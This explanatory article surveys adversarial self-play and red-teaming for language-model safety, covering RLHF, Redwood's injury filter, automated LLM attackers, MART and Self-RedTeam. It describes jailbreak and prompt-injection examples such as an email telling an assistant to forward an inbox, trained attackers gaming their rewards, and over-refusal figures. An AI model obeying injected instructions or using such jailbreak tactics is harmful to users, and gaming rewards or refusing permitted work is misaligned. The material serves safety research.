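# Training AI systems against an adversarial opponent, with human feedback as the referee

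## What the method is and the terms it needs

Adversarial self-play trains AI systems by having one model, the attacker, produce inputs meant to make another model, the defender, misbehave. A referee decides which model won, and both learn from the result. Developers use the method mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make them harder to talk into giving dangerous help and harder to hijack through text they read while working. No formula separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so the referee is usually a person or a model trained to predict what people would decide.

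*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a game that an attacker and a defender play in rounds. The attacker starts from a topic, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and rewrites it so that the harmful purpose is harder to spot. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. The referee, here a model that labels text, checks whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If the answer is harmful, the attacker gains points and the defender loses the same number; if it is safe, the reverse happens. A learning algorithm then adjusts both players, so that the attacker becomes slightly more likely to write the kind of prompt that worked and the defender slightly less likely to give the kind of answer that lost. Each player therefore faces a changed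 opponent in the next round. Some of the starting topics are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files, because a defender that met only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing everything.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is easy to write down for a video game, but nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer that does no harm". Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead learned the reward from human comparisons. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to predict these choices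 and used its predictions as the reward for training the agent. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their recipe has three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, still gives as the basic pipeline:

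1. People write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 prompts in this case), and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings.
3. The model answers another set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers that score well.

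The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect such numbers with human choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives it in two equivalent forms, which for two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ read:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

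Equal scores predict that people will choose each answer half the time. A one-point lead predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a three-point lead predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison, with $y_w$ the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the reward model pays a penalty of

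$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training lowers the average penalty. If the model already puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the penalty is about 0.31. If it has the pair the wrong way round by one point, the penalty is about 1.31.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no predictions. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labellers' own written answers averaged zero. The formula also implies that people almost always pick the higher-scored option when the gap is large, which overstates their reliability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits the predicted chance of picking the higher-scored option to 95%, however large the gap.

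The reward model only approximates human judgement. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. A model trained hard to maximise the reward model's score can find answers that score well without being good. To limit this, the third step subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those it learned by imitation.

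### Why a fixed set of prompts is not enough

The third step improves the average score over a collection of prompts, $D$. A prompt unlike any in $D$ has no weight in that average, however badly the model would answer it. The prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted text written, questions answered or ideas suggested, so they were mostly unlike the prompts that someone trying to misuse a model would write.

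The obvious fix is to add known attacks to $D$. Developers do this, and it helps against those attacks. But Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks are small, so models overfit. The models learn to resist the patterns in the collection but stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses the same weakness. Liu and colleagues argue that alternating new attacks with retraining doesn't solve the problem either. Each batch of attacks exploits the quirks of a frozen model, and retraining removes those quirks, so the defence always trails the latest attack.

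Hence the adversary. Instead of drawing prompts from a fixed collection, training lets a second model choose them and rewards it when the defender answers badly. Liu and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies, $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's answer, and $r$ the referee's score. The defender still maximises an average. But the attacker now decides what goes into the average, and it gains by filling it with the defender's worst cases, or at any rate the worst cases it is able to find.

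### Terms for attacks and for games

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because it fails on them. It began with image classifiers. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon. They then trained the classifier on altered photographs with the right labels. Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail, whether or not the system is then trained on them. For example, a company might pay testers to spend a week trying to get private data out of an unreleased chatbot.

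Two kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override those the model should obey. Wallace and colleagues call it direct when the user types it, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the owner's rule against discounts. They call it indirect when it appears in third-party material, such as an email containing a line that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The content of a jailbroken answer is itself the problem, but forwarding an inbox is fine if its owner asked for it, so a referee judging injections has to know who gave the instruction.

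The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, which can be calculated in more than one way. Wallace and colleagues count the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post announcing the same system, reports an average over all attempts for some of its results. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and succeeds once in 50 of them and never in the rest, its success rate is 50% by scenario and 5% by attempt. A reader who compares two published rates without checking how each was calculated can therefore be off by a factor of ten.

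Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer. It is the easiest way for a model to look robust because, as OpenAI notes, a model that does less is harder to attack. An attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of over-refusal.

The remaining terms come from game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts as plus one and a loss as minus one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when both choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, since no other strategy does better against an opponent who plays that way. In the red-teaming game, equilibrium would mean that the attacker couldn't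 gain by changing its prompts, nor the defender by changing its answers, as long as the other didn't change. The definition doesn't provide a way to reach equilibrium or guarantee that training will reach it.

### What Go had and language lacks

In self-play, a model trains against itself, a copy of itself, or another model learning at the same time. The method became well known through board games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without them and improved by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner and a computer can count the score, so no person had to judge the games. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe that even a novice who cannot judge a single move by a strong program can judge a finished game by seeing which side has the higher score.

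A finished conversation has no score, which was a problem for Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) when they took AlphaGo Zero as their model in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. They note that red teaming, negotiation and bargaining all need human judgement or a reward model to determine who won, so they chose a word game instead. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it, while the defender tries to guess the word without saying it inadvertently. A program determines the result by searching the text for the word. After three rounds of self-play, the open model LLaMA-2-7B's average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 49.2 to 52.6. The best comparison model reached 51.2, so the gain from the game itself looks real but small. This is some evidence that self-play carries over to language when a program can determine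 the winner.

Safety training rarely offers that convenience. Some prompt injections come close, because a program can check whether an AI agent sent a planted password to an outside address. But someone has to judge whether an answer about mixing medicines is dangerous or only frank. People cannot judge every round, so Irving and colleagues, who wanted human judges, expected to train a model on a sample of human verdicts and let it decide most games, as Christiano and colleagues had done with their video clips. Human feedback in adversarial self-play therefore mostly acts as referee through a model trained on it, and both players learn from that model's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

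### Who plays whom

Researchers have arranged the players in four main ways:

- One model plays both roles, switching between the attacker's instructions and the defender's. Liu and colleagues do this, and keep each role's private reasoning hidden from the other. It saves the cost of a second model.
- Two separate models play, each with its own parameters and its own reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for this on the ground that the two sides' aims are not exact opposites, so the game should not be zero-sum; its attacker, for instance, loses reward for trivial prompts. In *DACE* (2026) the attacker and the defender take turns to learn, and the defender trains on old attacks mixed with fresh ones so that it doesn't forget how to resist them.
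- One attacker plays against many different defenders that learn alongside it, as in OpenAI's GPT-Red.
- Two models compete before a judge, and the danger is that one of them will deceive the judge. Debate, the proposal of Irving and colleagues, is the best-known case.

Self-play preference methods, such as SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) and Nash learning from human feedback, also train a model against a copy or an earlier version of itself. In these methods, the opponent answers the same prompt as the model, and the model learns to give the better answer. Neither side writes prompts to make the other fail, so these methods do not search for failures that a fixed set of prompts misses.

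## Finding failures and retraining on them: human and automated attackers

The self-play games grew out of a slower process in which developers searched for an input that made a model fail, asked someone to confirm the failure, retrained the model on the labelled example, and then repeated the search. At first people wrote the attacks, but by 2023 language models were writing them too.

### The case for hunting rare failures

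Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, argued for the loop in 2018 as a way to deal with rare catastrophes. A failure that almost never happens barely changes the average reward that ordinary training improves. Suppose one in every million of a model's outputs is catastrophic. If people check 50,000 outputs during training, there is a 95% chance that they see no catastrophe, which leaves training with nothing to correct. After release the model might produce 200 million outputs, about 200 of them catastrophic.

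Christiano's answer was to train an adversary to look for inputs that cause a catastrophe. An overseer judges whether the model's response to each input really is catastrophic, and the model then trains on the failures. If the adversary eventually finds nothing, developers can hope that there is nothing left to find. He attached several conditions:

- The overseer has to recognise a catastrophe when it sees one. Christiano thought the method much likelier to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model in training, which he hoped to achieve by giving human judges the help of AI systems.
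- The adversary has to find the failures that the world would otherwise find. He considered this the basic problem. Suppose that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The tenth then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, and the world is far more varied than any training procedure.
- The search has to aim at the right failures. In what he called a benign failure, a model meets an unfamiliar situation and blunders. In a malign failure, it goes on acting competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither possible nor necessary to rule out every benign failure, and placed his hopes on eliminating malign ones.
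- Training has to settle on a model without the failures. He thought this less likely to be a fatal obstacle.

Even if an adversary met the second condition, developers couldn't be sure that it had, because when a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is safe or the search is weak. Christiano suggested making the adversary's job easier, for instance by letting it inspect or alter the model's internal computation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on his framework.

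### Redwood Research's injury filter

Christiano also proposed the project that tested the idea at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI alignment lab. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a stand-in for catastrophe that people could recognise without special training. A language model received three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth that didn't introduce a physical injury to any character.

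The team left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a smaller model, a classifier, to estimate the chance that each proposed sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the story-writing model generated another. The classifier was therefore the defender, and every injury it let through counted as a catastrophe.

To avoid blocking too much, the team also measured how the filter affected quality. Contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the team chose the strictest threshold at which people still liked the two about equally. At that threshold, the filter blocked anything with a score above roughly 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but a story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the writer produced another. On a task with fewer good answers, a filter this strict would probably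 reduce quality more.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 passages, drawn from fan fiction and labelled by contractors. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages from scratch and could check the classifier's score as they went. They could submit a passage if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 5%. This round added 1,492 passages to the training data.
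2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote existing passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it. This added 4,904.

After each round the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. To see whether the training had helped, they timed contractors attacking the first classifier and the last:

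| Average time to find a failure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (95% interval 16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier, but the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor using the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the hardened classifier, not much longer than an unaided contractor had needed to beat the original.

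Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary story text. The team labelled 100,033 fresh passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three retrained versions missed three, two and two. The original missed so few that even a test of this size could hardly have detected an improvement. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about resistance to deliberate attack, but almost none about rare failures in normal use.

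In an August 2022 interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. But after the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

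The team had several explanations. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. As a result, the training data contained few blatant injuries of the kind the classifier later missed. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse whatever tactic was working. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of these attacks, without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere.

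Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury. Many failures happened because a small model didn't understand what it was reading. These failures are benign in Christiano's sense, and using a bigger model would have fixed some of them without revealing much about alignment. He wanted future tasks on which a model could fail only by doing something skilful. Given these flaws, the team didn't treat the project as a fair negative result for adversarial training, which seems right. But the project does show that a few rounds of attack and repair can leave glaring failures, even with paid attackers and good tools.

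Filan asked why the team hadn't automated the attacker. Ziegler replied that a program can easily alter a passage until the score drops, but someone then has to check that the passage still describes an injury. If a model could check that reliably, the team should have used it as the filter. Filan objected that an automated attacker would still be useful for showing people which passages to label. Ziegler agreed, but neither of them suggested a way to do without the human referee.

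### Language models as attackers

Human attackers find failures slowly, and more slowly still as the defending model improves. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the other types tested showed no such trend. An hour of human effort therefore finds the fewest failures in the models that most need this testing.

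Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had already tried handing the writing to a model. Their defender was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and their attacker was Gopher too. For a referee they trained a smaller classifier on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. It gave each reply a probability $r$ of being offensive. They compared four ways of producing questions:

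- **Plain prompting.** The attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. Nothing in the prompt called for provocative questions, yet 3.7% of half a million of them drew an offensive reply, which came to 18,444 failures.
- **Prompting with examples.** The prompt included five earlier questions, chosen at random with weights proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1. The new questions provoked more offensive replies and were about as varied.
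- **Supervised learning.** The attacker trained on the questions that had already worked. It succeeded about as often as with examples in the prompt, but its questions were less varied.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The attacker earned a reward of $-\log(1-r)$, which is 0.7 when the classifier gives even odds, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

Reinforcement learning produced the strongest attacker and the narrowest. To stop it from repeating a single winning question, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. They minimised

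$$\alpha \cdot (\text{drift penalty}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{reinforcement-learning loss})$$

so that a smaller $\alpha$ gave the attacker more freedom to chase reward. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found one weakness and kept going back to it, an example of mode collapse. At $\alpha = 0.4$ its questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid people. The 40% figure is thus a poor guide to how many different things were wrong with the chatbot, since repairing one pattern might have removed most of it.

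Besides drawing out insults, the attacker used suitable prompts to get the chatbot to recite private training data, give out real people's phone numbers as its own, and talk about some groups of people more offensively than others. Its questions were also less often offensive themselves: 36% of the questions that people wrote were offensive, against at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% from plain prompting. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated attackers find different failures and that developers should use both. They also warned that any failure their classifier missed would stay hidden.

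### MART: retraining the attacker as well

Perez and colleagues suggested ways to fix the failures they found, but their experiment only searched for them. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeatedly searched for failures and retrained the model to fix them. They worked at Meta, where more than 350 people had spent months attacking the company's Llama 2-Chat model by hand, and they wanted to achieve similar safety with about 2,400 human-written attack prompts. They used 1,700 of these for training and kept the rest for testing.

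The attacker and the defender both began as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Two existing reward models acted as referee, one scoring safety and the other helpfulness. Each round went as follows:

1. The attacker received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The defender answered them, and the reward models scored the answers.
3. Where the safety score was low, the attacker had won, and it trained to write more prompts like that one.
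4. Where both scores were high, the defender trained on its own answer.

The helpfulness score was meant to discourage over-refusal. In one case the defender flatly refused to write an insulting tweet and scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the answer didn't go into its training data.

Under this design, the defender learned mainly from prompts it had already handled well, because when it failed on a prompt, there was usually no good answer to learn from. Ge and colleagues worked around this in the first round by adding a safety warning to the prompts, which produced better answers to train on. In the last round, they also worked around it by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping one that passed.

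The share of unsafe answers, as judged by the safety reward model, changed as follows:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's attack prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Ge and colleagues reported an 84.7% reduction in violations on held-out human attacks. But the reward model that measured this reduction had also selected the training data, so they asked people to judge the same answers. By the human count, violations fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about 54%. This is the better figure to use, and it is still a large improvement. Helpfulness scores on the team's own test fell by only 3–4% between the first round and the fourth.

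In the second round, the attacker's success rate rose slightly, even though the defender had become safer on both fixed sets of prompts. A developer who tested only on the fixed sets would have seen steady progress and missed that the retrained attacker still succeeded almost a third of the time.

The defender then pulled ahead, and after four rounds the attacker succeeded too rarely to supply enough training data for a fifth. Ge and colleagues stopped there and suggested that further progress would need human attackers or other attack methods. The attacker had searched only single prompts resembling the human-written ones, and had run out of successes there. Later work went beyond such prompts. *MTSA* (2025), which uses MART as a baseline, extends multi-round red teaming to conversations of several turns. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon found up to 195% more vulnerabilities in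 non-English conversations than in standard tests with single English prompts (*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, 2025).

### One defender behind

MART retrained its attacker after every round, but the attacker still lagged behind the defender. The attacker learned from its wins over one version of the defender, and by the time it could use what it had learned, the developers had replaced that version with a new one. The defender also lagged behind the attacker, a problem Liu and colleagues describe, so its low failure rate on one batch of prompts did not show how it would do on the next.

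How much this matters depends on how specialised the attacks are. Ge and colleagues also tried greedy coordinate gradient, an automated search for odd strings of text that make a particular model comply with harmful requests. These strings caused more harmful answers than any other method in the first round, but lost their effectiveness once the defender had retrained. An attacker that relied on examples in its prompt and never updated its own parameters performed worst.

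Redwood's results suggest that most of the weaknesses found after retraining had been there from the start and were not created by the retraining. Attacks that contractors designed for the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones. Weaknesses are more likely to go unnoticed when the defender is frozen, because an attacker who has found a reliable trick can keep using it until the next retraining and has little reason to look for others. Redwood's contractors did this, and so did the reinforcement-learning attacker, which kept using one word.

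Redwood's remedy was to collect attacks in many small batches and retrain after each, so that a trick would stop working soon after someone discovered it. This is slow and expensive with paid contractors. If one model serves as the attacker and another as the referee, the batches can shrink until the attacker and defender both update after every exchange of prompts and answers. Liu and colleagues train Self-RedTeam this way.

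## One model playing both attacker and defender

The attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam are the same model, so they share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What the model learns in one role therefore also changes its behaviour in the other. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid running a second model, and they wanted the model to find and correct its own blind spots without adapting to the habits of an outside attacker.

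### How a round works

Each round starts with a seed, which is a short, plainly worded request. A program draws it from 26,000 in WildJailbreak, a public collection of safety prompts. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious without making them harmful. After the defender answers, a separate classifier, WildGuard-7B, gives yes-or-no judgements on whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The program turns these judgements into a reward for each role.

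In both roles, the model writes its reasoning before its move, with markers that let the program separate the two. The opponent and the classifier receive only the move. If they also received the reasoning, it would reveal the attacker's plan, and the attacker would gain little by disguising its prompt. The starting models had not learned this format, so both roles also earn a small reward for following it.

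### What each outcome is worth

The defender's reward from the game has two parts. The first depends on whether the answer is harmful:

$$R_{D,\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the answer is safe} \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the answer is harmful} \end{cases}$$

The second depends on whether the defender refused the right prompts:

$$R_{D,\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if it refuses a harmful prompt or accepts a harmless one} \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if it accepts a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one} \end{cases}$$

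The attacker receives the negative of each part. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ are both 1, the main outcomes are worth the following:

| Attacker's prompt | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
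| Harmless | Safe answer, no refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward of 2 in every round. When half the prompts are harmless, that defender averages 1, a defender that complies with everything averages 0, and only a defender that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts averages 2. The harmless seeds have this effect only because the reward includes a refusal part. The harm part alone would give every refusal full marks, because a refusal is safe whatever the prompt.

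The zero in the second row discourages the defender from answering a harmful prompt safely without refusing it. Suppose the attacker asks for a program that deletes government files, and the defender explains how agencies back up their files. That answer is harmless, but it earns 0 where a refusal would have earned 2. Liu and colleagues added the refusal part to get more nuanced behaviour than blanket refusal. It does that for harmless prompts, but for harmful ones it pushes the model towards refusing outright, even where a careful partial answer would serve the user better.

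The rewards in the table also encourage the attacker to turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts, because a harmless prompt can earn it at most 0, by provoking a needless refusal, while a harmful one can earn it 2. The defender would then have only harmful prompts to train on. To prevent this, the attacker gets an extra reward when WildGuard puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed, and a penalty when it doesn't.

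When one player earns a reward for format or for faithfulness to the seed, the other has no matching loss, so the full game is not strictly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at a Nash equilibrium would answer every prompt safely, but they proved it for a simpler game without these rewards.

### Updating one model for two roles

In each training step, a frozen copy of the model plays a batch of rounds against itself. Training then updates the weights, and the updated model plays both sides of the next batch. As in InstructGPT, the reward includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

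Before the update, the program rescales the results. For each role $P$, it subtracts that role's average and divides by that role's spread:

$$A^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - \text{mean}_P(A)}{\text{std}_P(A) + \epsilon}$$

Here $A$ is the reward after the drift penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues found it particularly important to do this separately for each role. A small example suggests why. Suppose the attacker wins three of four rounds early in training, and the fourth is worth 0 to both players. The attacker's rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 0, and the defender's are −2, −2, −2 and 0.

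These eight numbers average zero when pooled, so both players' results from the fourth round stay at zero and the model learns nothing from the only round that went differently. Rescaling each player's numbers separately turns the attacker's into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and the defender's into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Training then most strongly reinforces the defender's one decent answer and most strongly discourages the attacker's one failed prompt.

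None of these rewards depends on whether an answer is pleasant or useful to read. When Liu and colleagues trained their starting Llama model on the game alone, its answers shrank to about a quarter of their former length. They therefore added supervised training on 30,000 ordinary prompts, half of them harmless WildJailbreak prompts and half from a general chat dataset. The starting model had written the answers to these prompts, so training on them pulls the model back towards its original style.

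### Self-play compared with a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The others were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and an "abliterated" copy of it, which had lost most of its tendency to refuse. To isolate the effect of self-play, they also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks and an attacker against a fixed defender.

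The headline result is a reduction in attack success of up to 95%. That figure comes from testing Llama on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. A defender trained on fixed attacks, with the same kind of supervised examples added, also reached 0.3%. Self-play therefore improved on the original model, but this result doesn't show that it worked better than training on fixed attacks.

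Disguised requests are a harder test. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, which Liu and colleagues kept out of training:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.6% | 86.4% | 67.5% |
| Defender against fixed attacks | 68.1% | 59.4% | 34.5% |
| Self-play | 51.0% | 31.8% | 14.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with supervised examples | 65.5% | 56.6% | 25.9% |
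| Self-play, with supervised examples | 53.9% | 48.9% | 21.4% |

Self-play did better in every comparison, by 17 to 28 points without the supervised examples and by 5 to 12 with them. The defenders trained against fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect at resisting those attacks. They did worse than the self-play defenders on new prompts, as one would expect if they had learned those particular attacks rather than the underlying problem.

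The advantage didn't extend to every test. When both methods included supervised examples, self-play and fixed-attack training scored within 1.5 points of each other on two other sets of disguised attacks, HarmBench's and DAN ("Do Anything Now", a family of jailbreaks that assign the model an unrestricted persona). Self-play kept a lead on WildGuardTest, but that test comes from the same project as the classifier that refereed the game, and WildJailbreak supplied the seeds. The recommended version, which includes supervised examples, therefore made its clearest gains on the tests closest to the training.

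Preliminary results from August 2025 include attacks spread over three turns of conversation, although the models trained only on single prompts. Self-play cut the success rate of these attacks from 76% to 42% for Llama, but only from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of what the defender learned therefore carried over to longer conversations, but 80% is still very high.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with two methods that work on a model's internal activity. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while that activity is disturbed. It resisted attacks better than self-play, but the resulting Llama complied with only about one of 250 harmless prompts (0.4%). Circuit Breakers trains a model to derail its own processing when it begins a harmful answer. With this method, Llama kept its conversational quality and 5% of DAN attacks succeeded, compared with 21% for self-play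 with supervised examples. The method made almost no difference to Qwen. Liu and colleagues call its impact limited. That seems too harsh for the Llama results, though self-play worked on both model families with the same settings.

### What happens to the attacker

The attacker trained against a fixed defender fell into mode collapse, like the earlier attacker that kept using the word "invisible". Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks each from this attacker and the self-play attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender embedded the request in a detailed story 86% of the time, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic 30% of the time.

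The entropy $H$ of such a distribution measures how evenly the attacks are spread, and $2^H$ gives an effective number of tactics. For example, an attacker that used four tactics equally often would have $H = 2$ and an effective number of 4. The self-play attacker scored 4.6, clearly higher than the other attacker's 1.9, although 4.6 out of 35 is still a small part of what attackers are known to try.

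The paper's main measure of diversity compares the meaning of attacks using numerical representations of sentences. By this measure, the self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker trained without self-play (an earlier version gave 21.8%), but only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the other attacker using a narrower range of attacks after training. A changing defender usefully stops the attacker from settling on one trick, but it doesn't make the attacker much more inventive than it was at the start.

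When the defender was fixed, the attacker also learned the cheat that the faithfulness reward was meant to prevent. The share of its prompts that kept the seed's class fell to about 50%. Half the seeds were harmless, so this is the share expected if the attacker made every prompt harmful.

When the attacker and defender share weights, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. Llama did this in 25% of 4,527 sampled attempts, the abliterated copy in 7%, and the Qwen models in 0.11% or less. An earlier version of the paper presented these refusals as an emergent safety feature, while the later one attributes them to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much. The later explanation better fits the difference between the model families. The refusals are mostly useless for training because they give the defender no attack to practise on.

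The Qwen models' weights retain the ability to write attacks as well as the ability to resist them. Anyone who gave the finished model the attacker's instructions might get it to produce jailbreaks for use elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest telling the deployed model to refuse requests in the attacker's format, running a safety classifier alongside it, and restricting who can download it.

### The cost in general ability

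Knowledge and reasoning scores hardly moved. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 68.0% to 67.6% after self-play with supervised examples. Conversation and instruction-following suffered more. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which one model's answers compete with those of a stronger model and a third model picks the winner, the win rates were as follows:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
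|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Self-play | 14.3% | 20.7% | 17.7% |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 21.2% | 34.9% | 21.4% |
| Self-play without written reasoning | 19.1% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

The supervised examples restored the Qwen models completely and Llama about halfway. Llama also became worse at following instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. Its score fell from 77% to 55% with self-play alone, and to 69% with the supervised examples. The examples made the Qwen models less safe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they raised the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks from 31.8% to 48.9%.

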